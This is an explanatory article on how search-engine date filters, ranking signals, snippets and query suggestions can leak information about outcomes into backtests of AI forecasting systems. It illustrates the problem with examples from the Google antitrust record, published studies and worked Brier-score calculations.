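# How present-day search ranking, snippets and query suggestions leak outcomes into backtests of AI forecasters

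## Backtesting a forecaster that can search

An AI forecaster is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a question about a future event and returns a probability. The question might be whether a central bank will raise interest rates in September, or whether a company will ship a product before the end of the year. Researchers judge the system much as they judge human forecasters, by comparing its probabilities with what happened.

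The cleanest way to test a forecaster that can search is to ask about events whose outcome nobody knows yet, save the forecasts and wait. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe this as the ideal in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, but point out that it can take months or years. For *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) collected 150 markets from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The median market ran for 89 days and the longest for 337. That is too slow for a developer who wants to know whether each change to a prompt helped.

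Researchers backtest a forecaster by giving it questions that have already resolved and having it answer as if on an earlier date, called the forecast date, *t*. Its searches actually run on a later date, the retrieval date, *T*. If a team in October 2026 tests a system on a question from March 2024, *t* is in March 2024 and *T* is in October 2026. The team can score the answers the same day, but the score is meaningful only if the forecaster knew nothing it couldn't have known at *t*.

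The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster that gives 80% to an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower is better, and researchers average the score over all questions. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster that adds no information. Differences between good systems are small on this scale, so a modest amount of hindsight could change their ranking. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave four recent language models the same evidence, and the best and worst scores differed by only 0.027.

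### Why the search tool has to stay

Forecasts often depend on news more recent than a language model's training data, so taking away the search tool would avoid the whole problem but leave the forecaster without that news. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, give the example of a market on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025. On 27 June Elon Musk announced a release just after 4 July, and the market's implied probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. OpenAI's o3, the model they found to be the best off-the-shelf forecaster, has a reported knowledge cutoff of 31 May 2024, so without search it could not have known about the announcement.

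The measured gains are consistent with this, with some caveats. On ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, the score of Alur and colleagues' system improved from 0.123 without search to 0.114 with its best search set-up. They report that earlier teams found no benefit from search, and attribute this partly to cruder search pipelines and partly to prompts that already contained market prices. Lee and colleagues found that search improved the overall score of all ten models they tried, although it worsened the score in 6 of 50 combinations of model and point in a market's life. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, report an improvement for all eight models they tested.

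These figures come from backtests, so hindsight might account for some of the apparent benefit of search. Tao and colleagues provide more convincing evidence because they saved the search services' output while the questions were still open. None of their four models beat a constant 50% forecast without the saved output, but all of them improved with it, two significantly, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 0.300 to 0.218. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) let models read only Reddit posts written before the forecast date and found a narrower benefit. Retrieval helped most models where users had discussed the event beforehand, but hurt where the archive held only speculation. A backtest without search would therefore measure a weaker system than the one people intend to use.

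### What happens between the query and the results

A search depends on work that the engine has done at many different times. Google divides its process into crawling, indexing and serving. Serving includes interpreting the query, ranking the pages and presenting the results, which are worth distinguishing here. Other engines differ in detail, but their order of work is similar enough to use Google as the example.

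**Crawling.** There is no central registry of web pages, so Google's crawler finds new pages mostly by following links from pages it already knows. An algorithm decides which sites to crawl, how often, and how many pages to fetch from each. Even if an article was written before the forecast date *t*, Google's stored copy dates from the crawler's last visit, which may be long after *t*. Google also runs the page's JavaScript in a recent version of Chrome, so a box of related stories beside a 2019 article can contain this month's headlines. Later events can also affect which pages Google knows about, since the crawler may have found an obscure page only because people began linking to it after the event.

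**Indexing.** Google next analyses the page's text, titles and images and stores the result in its index, a very large database. It groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one to show. It does not index every page. If an article has not changed since *t*, its text is the same as it was on the forecast date, but the engine's estimate of the article's date and its choice of which copy represents a much-reprinted story are as of *T*.

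**Interpreting the query.** The engine then works out what the query means. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes language models that correct spelling and supply synonyms, so that a search for changing a laptop's brightness also finds a page about adjusting it. Google also lists AI systems that connect words with concepts even when the page and the query share no exact terms. The typed words can belong to the forecast date only if they were written without hindsight, and the associations used to interpret them are those the engine has learned by the retrieval date. For example, a surname that meant nothing in particular at *t* may by then be associated with a scandal.

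**Ranking.** Most queries match far more pages than anyone will read, so the engine has to order them. Google says it uses hundreds of factors, including links from other prominent websites and aggregated data on how people interact with results. Its guide to ranking systems also describes systems that favour fresh pages when a query calls for them. A search for "earthquake" ordinarily returns advice on preparation, but may return news if an earthquake has just happened. Google changes these systems regularly. An old page's own words and old links still count, but the engine ranks the page at *T*, using the rules and data of *T*. Paleka and colleagues observe that asking Google for results from 2022 does not restore the 2022 search algorithm.

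**Presenting the results.** Finally, the engine shows the user titles, dates, a snippet (the short text under each result) and perhaps suggestions for further searches. The words in a snippet may be old, but software running at *T* picks them, usually to fit the query. This matters more for AI forecasters than for people, who can click through to the article. Some search services made for language models return page content or excerpts chosen for the query, and in the ForecastGym experiments the models read only that returned text, with no separate step for opening the full page.

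### What a date filter does

A date filter acts on one step of a search. It compares the date the engine has assigned to each page with a day the user has chosen, and drops the pages on the wrong side of that day. On Google, a user can type the filter into the query, as in "avengers endgame before:2019". Other services have a parameter for it; *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses Brave Search's "freshness" parameter. Most backtests enforce the forecast date either with such a filter or by checking the publication dates that pages report, according to *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

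Date filtering then depends on the date Google assigns to each page, which Google acknowledges can be wrong. When it introduced the typed operators in April 2019, its search liaison account warned that "it can be difficult for us to know the exact date of a document" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2019). The account explained that site owners have no standard way to mark when they published or republished something, so users might find incorrect or imprecise dates. Google was more confident about the dates of news stories. Six years later the operators were still in beta, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* (2025) quotes Google's Danny Sullivan giving much the same warning and adding that some pages carry no date at all and some do not indicate an update.

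The problem extends beyond a few sloppy websites, because the date Google attaches to a page can refer to either of two events. According to Google's documentation for site owners, the date is an estimate of when someone published the page or significantly updated it, based on several factors because any one of them can fail. If the estimate reflects first publication, a 2023 page passes a filter set to 2024 along with any paragraph added in 2025.

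The filter can also wrongly drop a page that was public at *t* because the page has no date. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had one. Of the dated documents, 6.7% had a date later than the day the search service returned them. Many of these were previews of matches and other events, and gave the date of the event instead of the publication date.

Date filters occasionally break outright. In August 2026, Android Authority's *It's not just you* (2026) reported that Google's drop-down time filter was returning pages from random dates across accounts and devices, while the typed operators seemed to work as before. Ordinary filtering errors are harder to notice than a fault like this. El Lahib and colleagues found at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of the questions they audited on Google.

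### Searching at *T* is not searching at *t*

Suppose, though, that the dates were perfect. Would the backtest then be sound? Tao and colleagues give a formal statement of the problem that helps to answer this. Write W_t for the content available on the web up to the forecast date, W_T for the content available up to the retrieval date, and S(Q, W) for the results that an engine returns when it runs the queries Q on the web W. A backtest with a date filter uses

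> { *d* in S(Q, W_T) : date(*d*) ≤ *t* }

that is, those documents *d* from a search of the later web whose assigned date is no later than *t*. The evidence one wants is

> S(Q, W_t)

the results of a search run at *t*, on the web as it then was. The notation leaves one thing implicit. The engine changes over time as well as the web, so the S in the first line stands for the engine at *T* and the S in the second for the engine at *t*.

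The two sets can differ in content if a page has an old date but newer text. They can also differ in selection if the later engine picks or orders old pages differently, and in presentation if it shows different parts of the same pages.

A hypothetical archive that recorded the date of every revision and could show each page exactly as it stood at *t* would remove the first difference. Every document in the results would lie within W_t, so the forecaster would read only what was public at the time. The other two differences would remain, because the engine of *T* would still determine which documents are retrieved from W_t and which passages are displayed. Tao and colleagues make the same point about searches over historical snapshots, where a later index or ranking can still determine which snapshots come up.

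An invented example shows how much this could matter. Given everything public at *t*, a regional bank has a 10% chance of failing within the year. A little-read article in the archive warns about its bond holdings. If the bank fails, journalists link to the article, which then has a 60% chance of ranking first in a search at *T*. If the bank survives, the article has a 10% chance of ranking first. A forecaster who knew these odds could forecast 40% if the article ranked first and just under 5% if it didn't. The expected Brier score would fall from 0.090 to 0.074, even though the article is old, correctly dated and unaltered, and the original 10% forecast already took its text into account.

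A real forecaster would read the ten or fifteen items it receives, find the warning among them and raise its probability, without doing this sum. The way the engine presents a result can have the same effect. Suppose a long profile of the bank mentions the bond holdings only in its ninth paragraph. At *t* the engine might have shown the profile's opening lines. At *T* it might show the ninth paragraph, because a lot of later writing has connected the bank's name to its bonds.

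A content leak is text written after the forecast date that appears in a retrieved page. The related-stories box is a content leak even though the article beside it is old, because the headlines in the box are new. An indirect hindsight signal is information about the outcome that comes from how a search engine selects, orders, suggests or summarises old material, rather than from the pages' own text. Better dating and closer reading of the pages can catch content leaks, but they are much less effective against indirect signals because the retrieved page may contain no text from after the forecast date.

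Two other leaks can spoil a backtest even without search. First, the forecasting model may have learned the outcome in training. Ye and colleagues note that this becomes more likely with each new model trained on data closer to the event. Second, the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who is asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a question first posed in 2021. The forecaster can infer that the answer is no, because the question could not have resolved yes before 2026.

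## How later events change the ranking of old pages

A search engine can rank old articles about a bank differently after the bank fails, even if the engine has no record of the failure. People react to the failure by linking, clicking and writing, and these actions affect the engine's scores.

The best public evidence about those scores comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) issued an opinion on remedies that describes several of Google's ranking signals, which are measurements used to score a page, such as the number of links to it. These are a trial court's findings, and Google has appealed, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). But much of the description rests on Google's internal documents and on testimony from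 its staff and expert witness. Other search engines that use links, clicks or a trained model could have the same problem.

*Google's 3 Pillars Of Search Ranking Via DOJ Documents* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023) reproduces a Google slide from the DOJ case that lists the three pillars of ranking as the body of a page, its anchors (links to it from elsewhere) and user interactions. If nobody edits a page, its body stays as it was on the forecast date *t*, but links and interactions keep accumulating until the retrieval date *T*.

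### Links

Google launched with PageRank, a method that scores a page by the links pointing to it. In its guide to ranking systems, Google still lists PageRank among the core ones, while noting that it has changed a lot. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score. The standard formula, for a web of *N* pages, is

> PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

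The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. Because every score depends on other scores, the engine starts by giving all pages the same score and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

The formula has no term for the date of a link. Suppose that at *t* nobody links to the article about the regional bank's bond holdings. If all scores are multiplied by *N*, so that they average 1, the article scores 0.15. The bank then fails, and twenty news stories link to the article. If each story has a score of 2 and contains 40 links, it adds 0.85 × 2/40 = 0.0425 to the article's score. The score rises to 0.15 + 20 × 0.0425 = 1.00, almost seven times its value at *t*.

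A search filtered to dates before *t* leaves out the twenty news stories, but their links still count toward the article's score. The engine would have to recalculate scores across the whole web for each cutoff date to remove that effect. Google doesn't describe any such adjustment in its guide.

Google's current version of PageRank probably behaves somewhat differently from the formula. In interview notes that the court cites, Google engineer H.J. Kim described PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source, and as one input to a broader quality score. If so, one link from a major newspaper might raise an old page's ranking more than twenty from obscure sites. The court also discussed a separate popularity score, which two exhibits suggest draws on the number of links and on visits made in Google's Chrome browser, but it heard no testimony about that score. The plaintiffs seemed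 to accept that most of the quality score comes from the page itself, which would limit how much links can change an old page's ranking.

The text of a link can also affect ranking. According to notes of Kim's interview published by the U.S. Department of Justice, anchors (link text), body and clicks are the key components of topicality, Google's estimate of how relevant a page is to a query. A journalist linking to the old article might use "early warning of the collapse" as the link text. If the engine treats those words as a description of the article, a search for the bank's name and "collapse" can bring up the article even if it never mentions a collapse. The forecaster would then see an old, correctly dated page at the top of the results for a word that nobody had applied to the bank at *t*.

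Later events can also raise or lower the ranking of a whole site. Google's systems mainly rank individual pages, but they also use site-wide signals. For example, Google can demote a site that attracts a significant volume of valid copyright removal requests. If a small newsletter became famous for foreseeing the bank's failure, all its older posts might therefore rank higher, including those on other subjects.

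### Clicks and visits

Google does not name any click-based system in its guide, but an internal talk included advice not to discuss the use of clicks in search except on a need-to-know basis.

The court record describes Navboost, a Google system that counts how often users click on a particular page for a particular query. According to notes of a call about Google's signals, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Navboost separates users by location and device type and uses the most recent 13 months of data. A larger log called Glue includes Navboost's data and records other behavior, such as how long users hover over a result.

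For a search run in October 2026, the 13-month window reaches back to about September 2025. If the forecast date *t* is in March 2024, the table contains no clicks from before *t*. If the question resolved in the summer of 2024, everyone whose clicks are in the table could have known the answer. If *t* were only three months before the search, about ten of the thirteen months would still predate it.

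People who look up a failed bank often want to know why it failed, so they are likely to open the article about its bonds and read it through. This helps the article's ranking because, according to Kim, the click signal has historically measured how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results.

A high position then brings more clicks. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, modelled this feedback. In their model, the popularity of page *p* at a given time is

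> *P*(*p*, *t*) = *A*(*p*, *t*) × *Q*(*p*)

where *t* can be any time. *A* is awareness, the share of the users under observation who have visited the page at least once, and *Q* is quality, meaning how much an average user would like it. Suppose the bank article has a quality of 0.8 and 1% of interested users have seen it, so that its popularity is 0.008. If the failure brings it to the attention of 25%, its popularity rises to 0.2 with no change to a word of the text.

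Without such a push, a good page can stay hidden for a long time. Pandey and colleagues cite a simulation in which a high-quality page took more than 60 times as long to become widely known when a search engine ranked pages by popularity as when people found pages only by browsing. They also ran their own experiment, in which 962 volunteers used a website of jokes and quotations over 45 days. One group saw the items strictly in order of popularity, while the other saw new items inserted just below position 20. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the second group, so the strict order had been keeping good items out of view.

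This feedback can either amplify or dampen an event's effect on the rankings. Once an event has pushed an old page to the top, the clicks it receives there help to keep it there. But pages that were already at the top at *t* benefit in the same way and may be hard to displace. Google has tried to weaken this feedback. According to an internal document quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025), the company found that an early measure of clicks was biased by a link's position and had to develop an adjustment.

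Pandey and colleagues argue that even the owner of the most popular search engine could not compare ranking rules in a clean experiment, because whichever rule it used first would have lasting effects on the web's links and visits. So a backtest that restored a ranking formula from 2022 would not restore the rankings of 2022 if the formula still used today's links and clicks.

### Models trained on later text

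Links and clicks accumulate on particular pages, but if the ranking model was trained after the event, the outcome can affect the rank of even a page that nobody has linked to or opened since *t*.

One of Google's top-level signals, RankEmbed, comes from a deep-learning model, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered whether Google should have to share the user data behind it. The name refers to embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and a model learns to give similar lists to texts that belong together, such as a query and the page that users chose for it. An engine can then score a page by comparing its list **d** with the query's list **q**, commonly using the cosine of the angle between them:

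> score = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| × |**d**|)

The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Retraining an embedding model can reorder old pages. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, one for calendars and one for US politics. A model trained in 2019 might represent the query "jan 6" as (1, 0.1). An almanac page at (1, 0) then scores 0.995, and an article on the Electoral College at (0.1, 1) scores 0.198. A model trained after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 might represent the query as (0.5, 0.9). The almanac page's score then falls to 0.486 and the Electoral College article's rises to 0.918, though neither page has changed. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, and retraining would also change the pages' embeddings.

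Learned rankers may matter more for AI forecasters than Navboost does. Navboost depends on earlier users having typed the same query, but a language model's queries can be long and unusual. A learned ranker can score a new query based on its similarity to other queries.

A ranker whose training data ends before *t* cannot carry this kind of hindsight, even if the search runs years later, which is why Paleka and colleagues suggest older embedding models or simple keyword rankers as remedies. The harm done by later training data depends on what the ranker learns from it. According to Kim, Google develops most of its signals by fitting a regression to data such as page content, user clicks and ratings by human judges. A regression that sets the weight of links relative to page structure is unlikely to reveal who won an election, but a model that has learned which names and places belong together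 might well do so.

### Queries that have changed their meaning

Later events can change how a search engine interprets a query, even if its scores for the pages stay the same. Someone who searched for "Wagner" in 2013 most likely wanted the composer. After the Russian mercenary company of that name mutinied in June 2023, many users were looking for the company instead. A search run today and restricted to pages dated before 2022 might therefore favour early reports about the company.

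The court found that Google uses its Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, to help interpret queries. The database holds five billion entries and 500 billion connections between them. An entry or connection added after *t* could affect how Google interprets a query in a backtest. The effect should be greatest for short, ambiguous queries, and smaller for a query like "Wagner Group mutiny risk", which already identifies the Wagner in question.

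If Google's systems for favouring fresh pages still operate when a user sets a date filter, searches on a subject that is in the news at *T* might also favour the newest pages the filter allows, those from just before *t*. For many questions, these are the most informative pages available.

### Articles that proved right

All these inputs could favour old pages about a subject that later became important. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in 2024 that ranking also favours pages that predicted the outcome correctly. In his example, once Israel has attacked Iran, earlier articles arguing that it would attack rise in the rankings, while articles that argued the opposite fall, and many disappear or go unmentioned. A language model that reads the top results will then lean towards the correct forecast, even if every article is a perfect copy from before the attack. Paleka and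 colleagues cite Branwen for the hypothesis that articles which became significant after *t* may rank higher than they did at the time.

Forecasting questions usually name their subject. If the question is whether Israel will attack Iran, search results about a possible attack don't reveal the answer unless the articles lean toward yes or no. But if the question is open, such as which bank will fail first, results dominated by one bank are a strong hint.

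Later events tilt the ranking towards one side only if people treat articles that proved right differently from those that proved wrong, which they don't always do. A confident prediction that failed can attract links from people who enjoy mocking it, and once an attack has happened, readers may ignore both kinds of article and read the news instead. A question about whether inflation will exceed 3.1% may never make any article famous. Branwen's argument is most convincing for surprising events that a few people publicly predicted, and he supported it with reasoning about how search works rather than with measurements.

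Even so, a modest tilt could matter a lot. Imagine a question with even odds and a forecaster that reads ten old pages, each leaning towards "yes" or "no". It reports the share that lean "yes", so seven pages out of ten become a forecast of 70%. Let *p* be the probability that a page leans towards the true outcome. If the pages are independent, the expected Brier score is

> (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/10

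where the first term is the square of the average error and the second comes from chance variation among the ten pages. Without hindsight the pages are uninformative, *p* is 1/2 and the score is 0.275, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. If later ranking raises *p* to 2/3, the score improves to 0.133. The forecaster has not become any cleverer.

A forecaster that accounted for the tilt could do even better. Seven "yes" pages and three "no" pages are 2⁷/2³ = 16 times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no, so even odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The forecaster's expected score over all possible mixtures of pages is 0.098.

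Real pages are rarely independent, since many news articles repeat a single agency report. If all ten pages repeated the same report, they would provide no more evidence than one page, and the forecaster that accounts for the tilt could infer only 67%. The forecaster that reports the share would score worse in general, because its forecast would always be 0% or 100%. The tilt would still improve its score from 0.5 to 0.333.

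The figure of 2/3 is arbitrary, and the size of any real tilt has to be measured. But even a rise from 50% to 53% would improve the score from 0.275 to 0.246. That difference of 0.029 is larger than the 0.027 between the best and worst of the four models that Tao and colleagues compared. The tilt would also be hard to recognise, because informed writers should be right more often than not even without hindsight. Finding that two-thirds of the old pages favour the true outcome therefore does not prove leakage. If 60% of the top pages would have favoured it at *t*, hindsight accounts only for the improvement from 0.184 to 0.133.

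### Pages that leave the index

A search engine can rank only the pages still in its index, and the court's opinion describes how Google chooses them. Google crawls trillions of pages, scores them and tries to exclude those without value to users. Data on what people search for helps Google include pages that answer their queries, so whether an old page is still in the index can depend on what people have searched for since *t*.

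The popularity and quality scores also help Google decide how often to recrawl a page. An old page that becomes popular after an event is therefore likely to have a more recent stored copy than one that nobody reads. If its owner has added a paragraph about the event, Google will probably index the addition sooner.

Branwen had the impression that Google had been "forgetting" old articles, and he pointed out that this would make date filters less reliable. Suppose an index holds 1,000 pages on a subject from before *t*, plus 20 later pages with false early dates. About 2% of the pages that pass the filter are misdated. If the index loses 900 of the 1,000 older pages, 120 pages pass the filter and about 17% of them are misdated, even though the engine dates pages as accurately as before.

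Which pages disappear from the index may also depend on the outcome. When a company goes bankrupt, its website often goes offline, and its optimistic press releases may drop out of the index. A search for old pages about the company would then return mostly what other people wrote about it. If the company survives, its press releases are more likely to stay indexed.

In *Multiple Presents*, Hellsten, Leydesdorff and Wouters (2009) repeated the same searches at different times to study how search engines rewrite the past. They searched for "frankenfood" and similar phrases, which opponents of genetically modified food used most heavily between 1998 and 2000. They searched AltaVista in January 2003, then both AltaVista and Google in January, February and April 2004, and sorted the results by the dates the engines gave.

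Both engines assigned a disproportionate number of pages to the most recent year. When someone updated a page, even slightly, and the crawler detected the change, the engine gave the page a new date, which moved it out of the year it first appeared. Between January and April 2004, the number of results Google reported fell for every year covered, and the total dropped from 5,184 to 3,553. Part of that drop may reflect a better estimate, because the number of records the researchers could download stayed close to 3,000.

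The content of the results changed too. Hellsten and colleagues compared how often different words appeared in the titles of pages dated 2003. The rank correlation between Google's January and April results was 0.62, where 1 would mean the words kept the same order of frequency. AltaVista changed more abruptly because it adopted Yahoo's search engine in April. The number of results it reported fell from 8,733 in February to 1,239 in April, and the correlation between those two months was 0.50.

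Hellsten and colleagues followed one topic on the search engines of more than twenty years ago and recorded which pages were returned, but did not study their order. They show that a search for a fixed past year can return different material within three months. The redating they found could also counteract the effect Branwen describes. Owners are most likely to revise an old page when its subject becomes important, and the new date would then put the page after the cutoff and exclude it from the backtest.

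### Searches for "jan 6", "wuhan" and "Yamal"

Paleka and colleagues looked for leakage by running date-restricted searches on subjects that had since become famous. They call some of their examples clear-cut and say they can only "(strongly) hypothesize" that the others are evidence of leakage.

| Query | Date restriction | What appeared | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihon Hidankyo | January to September 2024 | A page dated 14 January 2024 that highlights the group's Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October | Misdating |
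| jan 6 | Before 2020 | First result: a wrongly dated page with later information | Misdating |
| jan 6 | Before 2020 | Second result: an article on how the Electoral College works | Hypothesised ranking leakage |
| wuhan | Before December 2018 | Prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology | Hypothesised ranking leakage |
| October 7 | Before 2022 | Prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East | Hypothesised ranking leakage |
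| Yamal | First half of 2022 | A discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, then 14, among the top five results | Hypothesised ranking leakage |
| TV show fantasy | Before 2011 | A prominent discussion of the book *Game of Thrones* | Hypothesised ranking leakage |
| June 18 | Before 2022 | Largely neutral results about the date | Comparison |

The Nihon Hidankyo page and the first result for "jan 6" are content leaks, so they provide no evidence about ranking. The other results could have ranked just as high at the time, and Paleka and colleagues had no search results saved from before the events to compare them with.

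Earlier prominence is a reasonable explanation for several of the examples. US law sets 6 January as the day for Congress to count the electoral votes after a presidential election, so an article on the Electoral College was already connected to the date. Paleka and colleagues go too far in saying that the article is relevant to the query only because of the events of 2021, although its second-place ranking is still surprising. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had opened China's first laboratory of the highest biosafety level before the cutoff. HBO ordered its *Game of Thrones* series in March 2010, so people discussing fantasy television that year had good reason to mention the book.

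"October 7" is harder to judge because the date already had military associations. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 started on 6 October. The results for "June 18" did not mention the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that date in 1815, so the engine does not automatically attach a famous battle to its anniversary. This only partly resolves the problem, because far more web pages cover a war that began in 2001 than one that ended in 1815, and a single comparison date cannot show what is normal. A few dozen randomly chosen dates would make a much better baseline.

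The example queries were also chosen by people who already knew what to look for. Someone in early 2022 would have had no particular reason to search for "October 7", and searches that returned nothing suspicious would make poor illustrations. The examples suggest that ranking leakage can happen, but they don't show how often it affects the questions in a backtest.

"Yamal" is the strongest of the examples. In early 2022 the word usually meant a peninsula in northern Siberia with enormous gas fields, and according to Paleka and colleagues, only visitors to a Barcelona fans' forum had heard of the young footballer. A discussion of him probably could not have reached the top five results then. Ranking may still not be the whole explanation, because a forum thread can keep the date of its first post while users add to it for years. A simple check would be to search for the surnames of other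 young players whom the forum discussed in 2022 but who never became famous. If their threads ranked just as high, the result could be explained without hindsight.

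## Query suggestions and query rewriting

Search engines build many of their suggestions from other people's searches, so a search run at *T* can introduce an idea from after *t*, even if the forecaster's own query contains no hindsight and every page in the results is old. For example, a forecaster placed in early 2022 would have had little reason to search for "Yamal", but a search engine may suggest the name because it has since become famous.

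### How search engines produce suggestions

Autocomplete suggests searches as a user types. Google says it bases these suggestions on real searches, looking for common queries that match the typed letters and also considering the user's language, location and past searches, and whether interest in a query is trending. In an example Google gave in 2020, more people probably search for a basketball team than for any one of its games, but if the team has just beaten a rival, autocomplete may suggest searches about that game.

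Query suggestions can come from documents as well as from users. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) mentions a library system that used document titles as completions. A date filter could cover those, because each title belongs to a dated document. Web search engines, however, generally use logs of earlier queries. *Qbias* (2023), a dataset of 671,669 suggestions from Google and Bing, points out that people have managed to influence suggestions, which supports the search companies' account of where suggestions come from.

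Google shows related searches with the results and generates them from the user's query and "other things people have searched for". "People also ask" is a group of questions related to the query, and clicking on one shows an extract from a web page. Google's guide doesn't explain where the questions come from. A blog post about one of the company's patents, *Googles related questions patent people also ask questions*, lists search queries and question-and-answer websites as possible sources, but a patent doesn't prove that Google uses the method.

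Spelling correction also depends partly on users. Google reports that one query in ten is misspelled and that it learns from whether people accept its corrections. It labels a correction "did you mean" when its confidence is fairly high, but shows results for the corrected query immediately when its confidence is very high, so a forecaster can receive results for words it never typed. In 2019 an engine might have changed "covid" to "corvid", a bird of the crow family, whereas since 2020 it is more likely to change "corvid" to "covid".

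### Whether a date filter affects suggestions

A date filter applies to documents, not to other users' queries. On its help page, Google describes related searches separately from the date operators and says it generates them from what it has learned about how people search. This suggests that a date filter leaves the suggestions as they are at *T*, though Google doesn't say so outright.

Autocomplete runs before the user submits a search. Pradel, Haak and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, collected autocomplete lists from a separate Google service by sending it a name, a language and a location. They repeated the requests twice a day for almost two years to see how the lists changed.

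Direct evidence about related searches is limited to one small example. DataForSEO's *Google Search Engine Parameters and How to Use Them* shows the response to an April 2024 search for "keyword tool", limited to pages Google had indexed in the past hour. The response still contains related searches. But the time limit may have changed which searches were suggested, and Google may treat a cutoff several years ago differently. Anyone with access to the service could check by sending the same query with and without a cutoff date and looking for phrases that nobody used before the cutoff.

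### From an event to a suggestion

Suppose the regional bank from the earlier examples fails two months after *t*. After enough customers search for its name together with "deposit claim", the engine starts to suggest that phrase to anyone who searches for the bank. A year later, a team runs a backtest in which the forecaster's simulated date is before the failure. The forecaster searches for the bank's name with a date filter and receives only articles from before that date, but "deposit claim" appears among the related searches.

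The forecaster might treat the phrase as a clue, and might also follow the suggestion to old articles about how much of the bank's deposits are insured, which it would not otherwise have looked for. One suggestion can lead to many more. In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) started with the names of 55 German politicians, used each Google suggestion as a new query, down to eight levels, and collected 21,407 suggestions.

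Even the number of suggestions for a politician's name might leak an outcome. After removing duplicates, Haak and Schaer had 48 suggestions for Andreas Bovenschulte, the mayor of Bremen, and 800 for Olaf Scholz, who had become chancellor two months earlier. Scholz had already been finance minister, so part of the gap must predate his victory, but a forecaster asked in early 2021 who would be the next chancellor could still learn something from a count made in 2022.

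A likelihood ratio measures how strong such a clue is. It compares the probability of seeing the suggestion if the event happened with the probability of seeing it if the event did not happen:

> odds after = odds before × P(suggestion | failure) / P(suggestion | survival)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank had a 10% chance of failing, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose "deposit claim" has a 60% chance of appearing at *T* if the bank failed and a 2% chance if it survived, since nervous customers sometimes search for it anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.02 = 30, so seeing the suggestion raises the odds to 30 to 9 and the probability from 10% to 77%.

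If the phrase does not appear, the ratio is 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41, and the probability falls to 4.3%. A forecaster that updated correctly in both cases would improve its expected Brier score from 0.090 to 0.052.

A missing suggestion is more informative if the event would almost certainly have produced it. If the phrase had a 95% chance of appearing after a failure, its absence would reduce the probability of failure to about 0.6%. This could matter for product launches, because people soon search for the price and reviews of a large company's new product. El Lahib and colleagues found a similar clue in the text of a page. Their date-filtered search for a question about a US–Iran war by 2024 returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

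But search engines also withhold suggestions. AP's *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024) reported that on 29 July 2024, sixteen days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, Google's autocomplete still did not complete "attempted assassination of tr" with his name. Google blamed outdated protections against suggestions about political violence. It also suppresses some suggestions about elections, disparaging terms attached to named people, and unconfirmed rumours after news events. These subjects are common in forecasting questions, and a forecaster can infer very little from a missing suggestion about them.

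A suggestion can also name an event that didn't happen. WebScrapingAPI's *Related searches results* includes "futurama reboot 2021" in a sample response. A forecaster being backtested as of 2019 might conclude that the cartoon returned in 2021, but Hulu did not announce its revival until February 2022. Publicity can make a misleading suggestion more popular. Haak and Schaer describe how Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google in 2012 over suggestions that defamed her. News coverage led more people to search for the same phrases and click on them.

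### How suggestions change after news events

Pradel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that events change suggestions. Between January 2019 and December 2020, they used proxy servers in ten European countries to collect more than 46 million suggestions for 793 politicians. On 6 June 2019, Google's German suggestions for Angela Merkel included "children", "harvard" and "mother". She then trembled at a public event. By 20 June the list included "trembles", "sick" and "parkinson".

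The study measures the change with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of suggestions two lists share divided by the number of distinct suggestions across both. The June lists have nine entries each and share three, so their coefficient is 3/15 = 0.20. For two lists from 18 January and 1 February, it is 7/11 = 0.64.

The effect depends on where the search appears to come from. On 20 June the French list for Merkel also mentioned her trembling, but the Portuguese list and the Dutch-language list for Belgium did not. Across all the politicians, suggestions were less stable in a politician's home country, where the average coefficient was 0.139 lower than elsewhere. A backtest that searches with American settings may therefore pick up more hindsight about American questions than Portuguese ones.

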